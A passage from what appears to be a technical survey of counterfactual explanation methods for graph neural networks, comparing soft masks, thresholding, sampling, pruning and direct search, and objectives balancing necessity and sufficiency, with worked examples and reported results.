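CF², from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022), works this way. It relaxes binary masks to real numbers for training and applies a threshold of 0.5 afterwards. The mask marks the edges that belong to the explanation, so each edge's weight in the counterfactual graph is one minus its mask value. Mask values of 0.49, 0.49 and 0 would reproduce the example above, and the method would return an empty explanation.

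Tan and colleagues also replace the number of selected edges, which has no useful gradient, with the sum of the mask values. This changes how solutions rank on the four-node graph. The spread-out mask has a sum of 0.98, slightly less than the 1.0 for deleting $a$ completely. Weakening $a$ alone to 0.31 also flips the soft prediction, with a sum of only 0.69, and thresholding would turn that mask into the correct deletion. Whether the relaxed problem leads to a counterfactual therefore depends on which of its solutions gradient descent reaches.

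A penalty on values between 0 and 1 can narrow the gap. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) adds the average of $m_e(1-m_e)$ over all edges to its loss, where $m_e$ is the weight with which edge $e$ stays in the graph. Srinivas and colleagues used the same expression for their gates. Its slope is $1-2m_e$, which is zero at 0.5 and only −0.02 at 0.51, so the penalty pushes least on the edges that are least clearly kept or removed. It also pushes each weight toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In the example, it would raise the weights of $a$ and $b$ to 1 and restore the original prediction, unless the prediction term outweighed it.

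### Introduced evidence

A fractional weight can also give the model information that it would not get from either keeping or removing the edge. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call this the "introduced evidence" problem and say that any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the graph. They include GNNExplainer among the affected methods because its final mask is still soft despite the entropy penalty.

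With degree normalisation, the message from each of the three neighbours in the four-node graph has a weight of 0.354. Giving the edge to $a$ a mask value of 0.5 lowers the weight of its message to 0.218, which is 62% of the original. It also raises the weights of the messages from $b$ and $c$ to 0.378, although their edges are not masked. A mask value of 0.5 therefore does not simply mean that an edge is "half as important".

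In the worst case, a fractional edge leads to a class that no deletion could produce. Suppose $t$ has one neighbour with the feature 1, and the model adds up messages without normalising them. If the edge has weight $p$, the message is $p$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute the score $|2p-1|-0.5$. The score is 0.5 with or without the edge, so the model predicts class 1 for both real graphs. At $p=0.5$ the score is −0.5 and the predicted class changes. Gradient descent on a soft mask could find this "counterfactual" even though no set of deletions corresponds to it. The example is artificial, but training on whole edges does not prevent a model from behaving this way at fractional weights.

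Yuan and colleagues distinguish soft masks, discrete masks and approximated discrete masks. In their view, discrete masks avoid the problem with soft masks, and approximated ones largely avoid it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) uses the same three classes and classifies CF-GNNExplainer as a soft-mask method. The label fits the values that CF-GNNExplainer trains but not the explanations it returns, which consist of whole edges.

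### Thresholding inside the loop

If a method applies the threshold in every round before running the model, the model never receives fractional edges. With the weights from the example, it would receive the original graph and predict class 1, so the search would continue instead of stopping at a false success. Rounding blocks the gradient, so the straight-through estimator sets $\partial B_e/\partial S_e\approx 1$ for a soft weight $S_e$ and its rounded version $B_e$, which passes the slope at the current whole-edge graph back to the adjustable number. This slope describes the effect of small changes to that graph, so it may not predict the effect of deleting an edge completely.

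Gradients can miss a counterfactual when several edges support the same prediction. Suppose a target has two neighbours, $u$ and $v$, and the model caps the sum of their messages at 1, so that the score is $\min(1,\,p_u+p_v)-0.5$, where $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the mask values of the two edges. The score is 0.5 in the original graph and stays there if either edge is deleted, but falls to −0.5 if both are. The smallest counterfactual therefore deletes both edges, yet in the original graph the slope of the score with respect to each mask value is zero. A search that starts there with the straight-through estimator would evaluate the same unchanged graph 500 times. The slopes are also zero for a soft mask that starts at $\sigma(1)\approx0.731$ for each edge, because the sum is still above 1.

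*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines thresholding with the straight-through estimator and can also add edges. Each candidate edit has a number between −1 and 1, which starts at 0. The graph given to the model includes the edit only if the number's magnitude exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. The experiments used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 for 200 rounds. With plain SGD, a number can then reach 0.5 only if its gradient has an average magnitude of at least 2.5. As with CF-GNNExplainer, the step size partly determines whether the search makes any edits.

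### Random masks with a temperature

A different remedy is to draw each edge at random during training, so that the model mostly sees edges that are nearly present or nearly absent. The difficulty is to pass a gradient through the random draw. The binary concrete distribution, also known as the Gumbel-sigmoid, moves the randomness into a separate number $u_e$, which the method draws uniformly between 0 and 1:

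$$m_e=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega_e+\log u_e-\log(1-u_e)}{\tau}\right).$$

Training adjusts $\omega_e$, while the temperature $\tau$ determines how close the samples are to 0 and 1. At any temperature, the probability that $m_e$ exceeds 0.5 is $\sigma(\omega_e)$, so $\omega_e$ is the log-odds of keeping the edge. For fixed $u_e$, the sample depends smoothly on $\omega_e$, with slope $m_e(1-m_e)/\tau$.

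The temperature $\tau$ strongly affects how discrete the samples are. At $\tau=1$ the formula reduces to $m_e=u_e$ for an edge with even odds ($\omega_e=0$), so the samples are uniformly random and 80% of them lie between 0.1 and 0.9. That share falls to 50% at $\tau=0.5$ and 11% at $\tau=0.1$. Lower temperatures also make the gradient noisy, because most samples have a slope near zero and a few have a very large one. Yao and Zhao use $\tau=1$, so for undecided edges their samples are no closer to whole edges than an ordinary soft mask. They therefore treat the trained mask only as a ranking and then test graphs made of whole edges.

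The four-node graph shows the difference between averaging edges and averaging predictions. If the edges to $a$ and $b$ are each present with probability 0.51 and the edge to $c$ is always kept, running the model once on the average graph gives −0.022, as before. Running it on each of the four graphs in which the edges to $a$ and $b$ are either present or absent, then averaging the scores by their probabilities, gives −0.186. The graphs without the edge to $a$ are counterfactuals, and they make up 49% of the sampled graphs. This kind of gap between the two scores is an error that results from GNNExplainer's use of the average graph.

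Sampling also helps with the capped model. Some samples weaken the edges to $u$ and $v$ together, so their sum drops below 1 and the slopes are no longer zero. How soon this happens depends on the starting probabilities. If each edge starts with a 90% chance of being kept, sampling whole edges removes both in only 1% of draws.

Yuan and colleagues describe two factual methods that train with such samples. PGExplainer trains a small network to predict the probability of selecting an edge from the representations of its two endpoints, instead of learning a separate value for each edge. All edges in the dataset share this network, so once trained, it can explain further predictions without retraining. GraphMask also trains a shared network, but it uses a separate mask for each layer of the explained model and replaces a dropped message with a learned vector instead of removing it.

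These choices are suited to finding which messages matter, but they make GraphMask's output hard to use as a counterfactual. An edge may be superfluous in the first layer and necessary in the second, but deleting it from the graph removes it from both. The learned vector that replaces a dropped message also has no counterpart in an edited graph.

### Top-k selection and pruning

A method can rank the edges and edit the $k$ with the most extreme values instead of comparing each weight with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues do both, applying at most $k$ of the edits that pass the threshold in each round, with a default limit of five. Setting $k$ bounds the explanation size from the start, but the right $k$ varies from node to node. Too small a $k$ leaves the prediction unchanged, and too large a $k$ may add unnecessary edits. When Tan and colleagues compared CF² with GNNExplainer, which needs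 a preset size, they chose 15 edges for molecules that have about 30 on average.

With the weights (0.51, 0.51, 1) and $k=1$, top-k selection has to break a tie between $a$, whose deletion produces a counterfactual, and $b$, whose deletion does not. So although ranking doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it still relies on the soft weights to order the edges correctly.

A safer procedure deletes edges in the order given by the soft mask and runs the model after each deletion, which takes at most $m$ runs for $m$ edges. Yao and Zhao use a coarser version. They delete edges in 40 to 80 batches and, after each batch, test a graph in which each edge is either fully present or absent. They then choose the point that best balances flipped predictions against deleted edges. In both versions, the soft mask only has to rank the edges well, and the relaxation gap no longer affects the final check.

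Deleting edges in order of rank often removes more than necessary, so several methods end with a greedy pruning step. The method puts back one deleted edge at a time and reruns the model. If the prediction still differs from the original, the edge stays in the graph; otherwise, the method deletes it again. If a search on the four-node graph returns the deletions $\{a,b\}$, restoring $b$ leaves the score at −0.333, so $b$ can stay in the graph. Restoring $a$ as well would bring back class 1, so pruning reduces the explanation to $\{a\}$, the smallest counterfactual.

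Zhang and colleagues prune because approximate gradients can leave redundant edits in the mask. They rank the edits by the size of their gradients and try to undo the least important first. In their experiments, pruning lowered the average number of edits from 1.71 to 1.62, while the share of changed predictions remained at 0.71. The reduction is small, perhaps because a budget of five edits and a penalty on their number had left little to remove. Running time fell from 6.12 to 3.00 seconds, which is surprising because pruning comes after the optimisation and needs extra runs of the model.

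The order of restoration can determine the result. Suppose $t$ has a single neighbour $h$, which has two further neighbours $u$ and $v$ with the feature 1. A two-layer model without normalisation adds up what reaches $t$ from $u$ and $v$ through $h$, so the score is

$$s=p_{th}\,(p_{hu}+p_{hv}),$$

and the model predicts class 1 if $s$ is above 0.5. The original score is 2. Deleting the bridge between $t$ and $h$ lowers it to 0, and so does deleting both outer edges. If a search has deleted all three edges and pruning starts with the bridge, the bridge can return because the outer edges are still missing. After that, neither outer edge can return, since one of them alone would raise the score to 1. Pruning ends with two deletions, although one would have been enough.

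Yao and Zhao constructed a similar case, in which their scan finds a two-edge explanation although the true minimum is one edge. They therefore call their results irreducible, meaning that restoring any single deleted edge would bring back the original class, but not minimal. Finding an irreducible explanation may take several passes over the deleted edges, because in some graphs restoring an edge brings back the original class at first but not after another edge has been restored. Yao and Zhao repeat the scan until a complete pass restores no edges. If the scan reaches its limit on model runs first, they report the explanation as a confirmed counterfactual whose irreducibility is unproven. Depending on the dataset, 35% to 83% of their successful explanations passed the full check.

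Their checks also depend on how an edge is deleted. Some of the explained models use attention, in which the weights of a node's incoming messages sum to one. When Yao and Zhao delete an edge, they set its message to zero but leave the other attention weights as they were in the intact graph. The same model would recompute those weights if it received the edited graph as a new input, and its prediction could change again, so a flip confirmed under their definition may not hold for the edited graph. CF-GNNExplainer avoids the equivalent problem in a GCN by recalculating the degrees after each deletion.

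### Searching over whole edges

A method can also search over sets of edges directly, without soft masks. The simplest such method is exhaustive search, which needs only the model's predictions. If it tests all single deletions first, then all pairs, and so on, the first set of deletions that changes the prediction is a smallest counterfactual. If the search ends without finding one, no set of deletions changes the prediction.

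A neighbourhood with 20 edges, about the size of those in Tree-Cycles, has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ sets of deletions. At one millisecond per run, testing them all would take about 17 minutes. A neighbourhood with 1,000 edges, close to the average in BA-Shapes, has $2^{1000}$ sets, or about $10^{301}$.

There are far fewer sets to test if only a few deletions are allowed. With at most three, the 20-edge neighbourhood has 1,350 non-empty sets and the 1,000-edge neighbourhood has 166,667,500. At the same speed, testing them would take just over a second for the smaller neighbourhood and about 46 hours for the larger. A limit of three seems reasonable, since Lucic and colleagues report fewer than three deletions on average for CF-GNNExplainer. So a learned mask is often unnecessary for small neighbourhoods.

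Yao and Zhao make exhaustive search practical by first deleting whole types of edge rather than individual edges. Their graphs have several types, such as co-authorship and shared keywords between papers, and they first search for the types whose removal changes the prediction. With ten types there are 1,024 combinations. Each run of the model tests one combination for all nodes at once, and the whole search takes about ten seconds. A combination that changed the prediction existed for only 17% to 34% of nodes, depending on the dataset. For these nodes, Yao and Zhao then restore individual edges within the deleted types. On ACM, a network of papers, this reduces the average share of deleted edges in a neighbourhood from 57% to about 11%.

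Greedy deletion is faster but loses the guarantee. In each round it tries every remaining edge separately and deletes the one that most reduces the probability of the original class. Three deletions from 1,000 edges take $1{,}000+999+998=2{,}997$ runs. The first round already finds $a$ on the four-node graph. In the capped model, however, no single deletion has any effect. If the neighbourhood contains many other edges without influence, they all tie with $u$ and $v$, and the greedy method has no basis for choosing the right pair.

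Two factual methods that Yuan and colleagues review also select whole elements greedily. Zorro, by Funke and colleagues, selects one node or node feature at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest fidelity. To measure fidelity, it keeps the selected elements fixed, replaces the rest with random noise, and checks how well the model's new predictions match the original. Causal Screening builds a subgraph edge by edge, always adding the edge that most improves the match with the original prediction. Both methods avoid introduced evidence from fractional masks and need no training, but Yuan and colleagues note that an early choice can lead either method to a local optimum.

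SubgraphX searches more broadly, using Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the whole graph, and each branch removes a node. The search repeatedly goes down from the root to a small subgraph and scores it. Later descents are more likely to follow branches that scored well, but they still sometimes take rarely visited ones. The score is a Shapley value, which averages the contribution of a part of the graph over many combinations of the other parts. SubgraphX approximates this average and restricts it to nodes within reach of message passing.

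Shapley values can detect redundancy that single deletions miss. In the capped model, adding the edge to $u$ raises the score by 1 if the edge to $v$ is absent and by 0 if it is present. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders of adding the edges, which is 0.5, and by symmetry the edge to $v$ has the same value. Yuan and colleagues consider the resulting subgraphs easier for people to understand, but note that exploring so many subgraphs takes more computation.

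A subgraph that supports a prediction is a factual explanation, so a counterfactual method still has to find edits that change the prediction. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) considers deletions only within the subgraph that SubgraphX returns. If that subgraph has ten edges, there are 1,024 possible sets of deletions, however large the rest of the graph is. The deletions only need to lower the model's confidence in its original prediction, because edge additions can then change the prediction. The restriction may exclude the smallest counterfactual if a second pattern outside the subgraph supports the same class.

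Direct search can also learn from earlier cases. In *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023) use reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose edits one at a time. The reward depends on the explained model's output and the number of edits so far. After training, their method, InduCE, applies the edit with the highest predicted probability until the class changes or the budget runs out. This is still a greedy search, but it uses the learned network instead of testing every edge. InduCE needs only the explained model's outputs, so that model can remain a black box, and new nodes need no separate training.

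### How hard the smallest edit is to find

Checking a proposed counterfactual is easy because it only requires removing the edges and running the model again. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this check takes polynomial time, even if the removed subgraph must also preserve the original prediction on its own. But Verma and colleagues prove that finding the smallest counterfactual is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

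Their proof translates the set cover problem into a graph. The problem is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. Verma and colleagues create a node for each set and each item, and link every set to its items. The target $t$ starts with no links to any set, and the model predicts class 1 only if $t$ can reach all the items. The only edits allowed are new edges from $t$ to sets, so each new edge chooses a set, and a smallest counterfactual is a smallest cover. The model must count only items within two steps of $t$, as a two-layer GNN would. Otherwise $t$ could reach the items of a set it has not chosen by passing through an item that two sets share.

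Since the construction permits only additions, it does not settle the problem for methods that only delete edges. A similar construction does. Give $t$ one neighbour for each of $n$ items, each with its own feature column, so that the sum of messages records which edges are present. For every set $S_j$ in the collection, add a hidden unit

$$z_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}p_i-|S_j|+1\Big),$$

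which equals 1 if all the edges belonging to $S_j$ are present and 0 if any of them is missing. The model predicts class 1 as long as at least one unit is active. To change the prediction, one has to delete at least one edge from every set. Doing so with the fewest deletions is the hitting set problem, which is equivalent to set cover and also NP-hard.

Both results concern the worst case over all possible models, including those constructed to make the problem hard. The difficulty comes from interactions between edges. If every edge added a fixed amount to the score of a two-class model, deleting the edges with the largest contributions first until the score changed sign would give a smallest counterfactual. But in a GNN, hidden units and degree normalisation make the effect of one deletion depend on the others. Trained GNNs vary in how far they are from the additive case, so finding the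 smallest counterfactual for a particular prediction may still be feasible despite NP-hardness.

Interactions can make a larger deletion less effective than a smaller one. On small neighbourhoods from a synthetic dataset, Yao and Zhao found that in 60 of 120 cases, some set of deletions changed the prediction, but one more deletion restored the original. On ACM, removing some of the edge types changed the prediction for 18% of nodes, while removing all of them changed it for only 14%. A smaller counterfactual may therefore exist even when deleting everything leaves the class unchanged.

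Even checking an explanation can be hard when it must meet stronger requirements. Qiu and colleagues call an explanation $k$-robust if it remains valid after up to $k$ changes elsewhere in the graph, and they prove that verifying this property is NP-hard. Their proof uses a GNN that spreads information like PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. The proof relies on the known difficulty of choosing the $k$ links that most improve a page's rank. For the same type of GNN, the problem becomes tractable if there is also a small limit on the changes at each node. These results do not establish how hard it is to find the smallest edit.

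### Masks and direct search compared

The table shows how many times each approach runs the explained model for one node. The mask counts are based on 500 rounds of training and exclude the backward passes that compute the gradients.

| Approach | 20 edges | 1,000 edges | Needs gradients | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask, threshold at the end | 500 | 500 | yes | none until tested |
| Hard mask, tested in every round | 500 | 500 | yes | any result is a counterfactual |
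| Greedy deletion, up to three edges | 57 | 2,997 | no | any result is a counterfactual |
| Exhaustive search, up to three edges | 1,350 | 166,667,500 | no | smallest, if it has at most three edges |
| Exhaustive search, all sets | 1,048,576 | about $10^{301}$ | no | smallest, or proof that none exists |

Masks are most useful for large neighbourhoods, because one backward pass gives a gradient for every edge, whereas greedy deletion runs the model once per edge to rank them. For 20 edges, greedy deletion needs fewer model runs than 500 rounds of training, and an exhaustive search of up to three deletions needs only a few times as many runs as the training. A method that needs fewer runs per node can still take longer overall, since many methods share work between nodes. In Yao and Zhao's experiments, the soft-mask methods took 2 to 5 seconds for a complete set of nodes, while their scan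 of whole-edge graphs took 1.5 to 6 minutes.

The choice between soft masks and direct selection can depend on the user's access to the model. Training a mask requires access to the model's internals, while exhaustive search needs only the predicted class. Greedy deletion works much better if the user can also see probabilities, because most single deletions leave the class unchanged and so can't be distinguished by class alone.

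Neither approach handles interactions reliably unless it tests the relevant combinations. A soft mask changes all edges together and can pick up some joint effects, but its slopes are local. The bridge example shows how this can trap it. Take the score plus a price $\beta$ for each deletion as the loss:

$$\mathcal L=p_{th}(p_{hu}+p_{hv})+\beta\,\big[(1-p_{th})+(1-p_{hu})+(1-p_{hv})\big],\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

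With both outer edges deleted, the loss is $2\beta$. Restoring either of them slightly would raise the loss at a rate of $1-\beta$. Weakening the bridge would raise it at a rate of $\beta$, because no message crosses the bridge any more and deleting it would only add to the penalty. The mask is therefore at a local minimum, although deleting the bridge alone would give a loss of $\beta$. Gradient descent finds the bridge when it starts from the full graph, where the bridge's slope is about twice as steep as those of the outer edges, but it may not from another starting point.

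Neither thresholding a soft mask nor reaching a local minimum guarantees the smallest edit, even if the result is a genuine counterfactual. Pruning doesn't guarantee it either. Yao and Zhao compared their full method with a simpler version that skips the search over edge types and deletes edges in order of gradient. Both versions end with the same kind of scan. On ACM, the full method succeeded for more nodes (22.4% against 17.4%), but where both succeeded, it deleted an average of 10.7% of the neighbourhood's edges, compared with 3.3% for the simpler version.

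## What the loss asks of the mask

The methods described so far look for the fewest edges whose removal changes a prediction, but these edges can describe the pattern behind it poorly. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule that a GNN classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with an NO₂ group attached. In their drawing, a counterfactual method marks three bonds. Deleting them breaks up the nitrobenzene and changes the prediction, but someone who saw only those three bonds would not recognise nitrobenzene. A factual method marks all of the nitrobenzene, along with superfluous bonds from other carbon rings. Both methods can train the same kind of mask on the same molecule, so the difference comes from the loss.

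### Necessity and sufficiency

A marked set of edges is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the explained model makes the same prediction from those edges alone.

A set of edges can have one of these properties without the other. In the capped model, where one of the two edges is enough for class 1, each edge is sufficient but not necessary. In a model that needs both edges, each is necessary but not sufficient. In both models, only the pair has both properties.

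A necessary set of edges can still contain superfluous ones, so a loss that rewards both sufficiency and necessity still needs a penalty on size. The oversized factual explanation in the drawing includes all of the nitrobenzene, so deleting the explanation's edges should also change the prediction. Tan and colleagues say such explanations tend to be "sufficient but not necessary", but the problem with these explanations is their extra bonds. The set of all edges is always sufficient, and it is also necessary whenever the model predicts a different class for the graph without edges.

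### The CF² objective

CF² trains an edge mask $M$ and a feature mask $F$, in which a 1 means that the entry belongs to the explanation. The same masks produce two inputs for the explained model: the explanation alone, and what remains of the graph without it. For the original class $y$, Tan and colleagues define a factual and a counterfactual strength:

$$S_f=P\big(y\mid A\odot M,\;X\odot F\big),\qquad S_c=-P\big(y\mid A-A\odot M,\;X-X\odot F\big).$$

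The ideal explanation has the fewest 1s in $M$ and $F$ for which $y$ beats every other class on the first input and loses to at least one on the second. For training, the sum of the mask values (their L1 norm) takes the place of the count, and a margin loss takes the place of each condition. If $s$ is the strongest class other than $y$, these losses are

$$L_f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\gamma+P(s\mid\text{explanation})-S_f\big),\qquad L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\gamma-S_c-P(s\mid\text{remainder})\big),$$

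and the method minimises

$$\|M\|_1+\|F\|_1+\lambda\big(\alpha L_f+(1-\alpha)L_c\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours strong explanations over small ones, and a larger $\alpha$ favours sufficiency over necessity. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha=0.6$ and the margin $\gamma=0.5$.

The margin has a less obvious effect on size. With two classes, $L_f$ reaches zero only when the explanation alone gives $y$ a probability of 75%, and $L_c$ only when the remainder gives it at most 25%. A change of class requires much less. On the four-node graph, with the features left unmasked, the losses are as follows:

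| Marked edges | Probability of class 1 from these alone | Probability without them | $L_f$ | $L_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.269 | 0.612 | 0.962 | 0.725 |
| $a$ | 0.622 | 0.417 | 0.255 | 0.335 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.709 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.038 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.612 | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.038 |

The edge to $a$ is both necessary and sufficient, because the probability falls below 0.5 without it and stays above 0.5 with it alone. But once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.5, the full objective is lower for $a$ and $b$ together. Tan and colleagues use values of $\lambda$ from 20 to 1,000, depending on the dataset. In this example, the margin makes the explanation larger than it needs to be, even without the sufficiency term, since with $\alpha=0$ the pair has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.4. Sarvmaili (2026), in *MPGE*, a method for explaining molecular predictions, uses a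 counterfactual loss that stops penalizing the probability once it falls to 0.49, which deleting the edge to $a$ alone already achieves.

### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Most datasets have no known correct explanations, so Tan and colleagues score the two properties directly, using terms from causal inference. They define the probability of necessity (PN) as the share of cases in which removing the explanation changes the prediction, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as the share in which the explanation alone preserves it.

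They explained three-layer GCNs on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, CiteSeer (a citation network of 3,312 papers in six classes), NCI1 (4,110 compounds tested against lung cancer cells) and Mutag₀, a subset of the 4,337 molecules in the mutagenicity dataset. For Mutag₀, they kept the 448 mutagenic molecules that contain nitrobenzene and the 1,853 non-mutagenic ones that do not. They left out 1,953 mutagenic molecules without nitrobenzene and 83 non-mutagenic ones with it. Nitrobenzene therefore predicts the label perfectly in Mutag₀, whereas in the full dataset fewer than one in five mutagenic molecules contain it.

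Each cell gives PN and PS in percent, followed by the average number of marked edges:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 72.2 / 45.6 / 6.0 | 75.3 / 41.1 / 5.8 | 76.7 / 68.2 / 6.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | 100 / 59.7 / 6.0 | 100 / 31.9 / 3.4 | 100 / 81.9 / 5.8 |
| Mutag₀ | 71.8 / 97.4 / 15.0 | 96.3 / 7.5 / 7.7 | 97.4 / 100 / 15.0 |
| NCI1 | 92.1 / 62.2 / 15.0 | 97.1 / 31.4 / 7.8 | 100 / 63.8 / 17.7 |
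| CiteSeer | 66.7 / 90.1 / 5.0 | 69.5 / 82.0 / 2.6 | 71.0 / 94.5 / 3.2 |

CF² has the highest scores throughout, although PN and PS are close to what its loss optimises. The known nitrobenzene bonds in Mutag₀ provide an independent check. On average, CF² marked 89% of them and CF-GNNExplainer marked 39%. The share of marked bonds that belonged to nitrobenzene was about the same, at 65% for CF² and 66% for CF-GNNExplainer.

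On CiteSeer, Tan and colleagues also masked features instead of edges. They report a combined score, the harmonic mean of PN and PS, of 72.8 for GNNExplainer and 83.6 for CF². The 72.8 must be an error, since GNNExplainer's PN of 71.6% and PS of 99.5% give 83.3, almost the same as CF²'s score.

Sufficiency is also a weaker result than it may seem when a test masks only edges. Sarvmaili points out that a GCN with one remaining edge still receives every node's features through the self-loops. For a molecule, the test therefore shows only that a set of bonds is sufficient together with all the atoms.

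Any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 gave better explanations than either extreme on the two datasets where Tan and colleagues varied it. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* nevertheless objects that a hand-set weight is a heuristic. Its method, NSEG, aims at the probability that an explanation is necessary and sufficient at once. This joint probability cannot be computed in general, so NSEG maximises a lower bound,

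$$\max\{0,\;P(\text{necessary})+P(\text{sufficient})-1\}.$$

In practice, the bound fixes the balance between the two properties at one half. To measure necessity, NSEG averages over many graphs other than the explanation, whereas CF² tests only the graph left after the explanation is removed. The weights of NSEG's size and entropy penalties are still set by hand for each dataset.

### A purely counterfactual loss for program code

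Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, left sufficiency out. Their method, CFExplainer, explains why a GNN classifies a piece of C or C++ code as vulnerable. The nodes of the graph are statements, and the edges are dependencies between them, such as the flow of a value from one statement to another. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,P\big(y\mid A\odot\sigma(M),X\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(A\odot\sigma(M),\,A\big),$$

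where $\alpha$ now balances the flip against the distance from the original graph. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which charges $-\log m$ for an existing edge with weight $m$. Reducing an edge to 0.5 costs 0.69, reducing it to 0.01 costs 4.6, and the cost of a complete deletion is infinite. The loss thus favours weakening many edges a little over removing one, the situation in which thresholding is least reliable. CFExplainer uses the mask only as a ranking and deletes a fixed number of edges with the lowest weights, eight by default. An exhaustive search through these eight, with at most 255 combinations, then looks for smaller sets that change the prediction.

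Chu and colleagues motivate the method with a buffer overflow in the video software FFmpeg. The program reads the size of a data chunk from a server's response without checking for negative values, then uses it to calculate how much to write into memory. In their illustration, the smallest counterfactual cuts only the dependency between the statement that reads the size and the one that calculates with it. A developer would know from this single edge which value to check, so the edge is more useful here than the whole pattern.

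Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer on Big-Vul, a dataset with 10,900 vulnerable functions from open-source projects, using the statements that programmers deleted or changed in the fix as the correct answer. With a GCN as the detector, 61.2% of CFExplainer's explanations were correct, against 59.1% for GNNExplainer, the best of six factual methods. "Correct" can only mean that the explanation included at least one of these statements, because on average it included 43% of them. With two other detectors the methods were tied or within a percentage point, and with the fourth CFExplainer led by five points. About 14% of the statements CFExplainer marked were part of the fix. Chu and colleagues did not compare it with CF² or CF-GNNExplainer, so the results are little evidence of whether a sufficiency term would have helped. They also describe the setting as black-box, although training the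 mask requires gradients through the detector.

### Any other class, or a chosen one

A vulnerability detector has two classes, so a prediction that changes from "vulnerable" can only become "not vulnerable". With more classes, the loss can be untargeted, where a change to any other class counts, or targeted, where only a change to a particular class counts.

Lowering the probability of the original class, as CFExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer do, is an imprecise way to get an untargeted flip, meaning a change to any other class. Suppose a node has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. One edit changes them to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first edit lowers the original class's probability further, but only the second changes the prediction. On Cora, which has seven classes, a class with a probability of 0.15 can still be the most probable.

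Yao and Zhao instead compare the original class with its strongest rival $c$ on the edited graph $G'$:

$$\max\Big(0,\;P(y\mid G')-\max_{c\neq y}P(c\mid G')+\kappa\Big).$$

This loss is zero as soon as some rival leads by $\kappa$, after which the node exerts no further pull on the mask. Replacing the inner maximum with the probability of one chosen class would push the mask towards that class, although a third class might still come out on top. A fully targeted loss compares the chosen class with all the others:

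$$\max\Big(0,\;\max_{c\neq t}P(c\mid G')-P(t\mid G')+\kappa\Big).$$

Every edit that reaches the target $t$ is also an untargeted counterfactual, so the smallest untargeted edit is never larger than the smallest targeted one. A targeted search may also fail where an untargeted one succeeds. The targeted search is still the right choice when the user asks about a specific alternative, such as why a model assigned a paper to databases and not to machine learning.

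In CF², Tan and colleagues define $s$ as the most probable class apart from $y$, but they don't specify which graph the model uses to compute the probabilities. If it is the original graph, the counterfactual term pushes the prediction towards a fixed runner-up, whereas if it is the graph left after removing the explanation, a switch to any class other than $y$ will do.

### Two objectives and a user study

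Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, kept the two aims separate and asked people how much each matters. They used small subgraphs around a node rather than a trained mask. Their counterpart to sufficiency is simulatability, meaning that a small subgraph yields nearly the same class probabilities as the full graph. Their counterpart to necessity is counterfactual relevance, which measures how much the match with the full graph's probabilities changes per element removed from the subgraph. This measure does not require a change of class, and it tests removals only within the subgraph, so it can miss redundant evidence elsewhere in the graph.

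The study used five papers from Cora. For each paper, Liu and colleagues prepared two subgraphs, one with high simulatability and one with low, and gave each subgraph two counterfactuals that differed in relevance. The participants had experience with Google Scholar and believed they were evaluating a search engine. After two practice cases, they rated on a five-point scale how well each subgraph reproduced the prediction, how important each removed part was, and how willing they were to accept the subgraph's probabilities in place of the originals. Liu and colleagues excluded one person who gave the same answer to every question, leaving ten people with ten cases each.

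Acceptance was much higher for subgraphs with high simulatability than for those with low simulatability ($t=-6.4$ for the difference between low and high). Among the subgraphs with high simulatability, acceptance also rose with counterfactual relevance. Participants found the removed part more convincing as a cause when its relevance was high, regardless of simulatability. Some subgraphs with low simulatability still received ratings of 4 or 5.

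The result favours explanations that have both properties, but the evidence is thin. The 100 ratings come from ten people and cover five papers, so they are not independent, and the reported p-values (below 0.00001 for the interaction) probably overstate the certainty. The acceptance question, whether people would accept the subgraph's probabilities instead of the original ones, is also close to a question about simulatability. The participants did not have to use an explanation to predict or change what the model does.

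Liu and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of the two measures would be a mistake, since a gain in one does not make up for a low value in the other. The measures' ranges also vary from node to node, which makes a weight hard to choose. Their algorithm enumerates connected subgraphs of up to four nodes, ranks them by each measure, and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks. No other candidate can then be better on one measure without being worse on the other. But adding ranks is still a form of weighting, so a candidate can win with a very good rank on one measure and a mediocre one on the other. The algorithm also excludes subgraphs with cycles to avoid circular reasoning about citations, but on molecules that rule would exclude the benzene ring.

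### Does sufficiency belong in a counterfactual loss?

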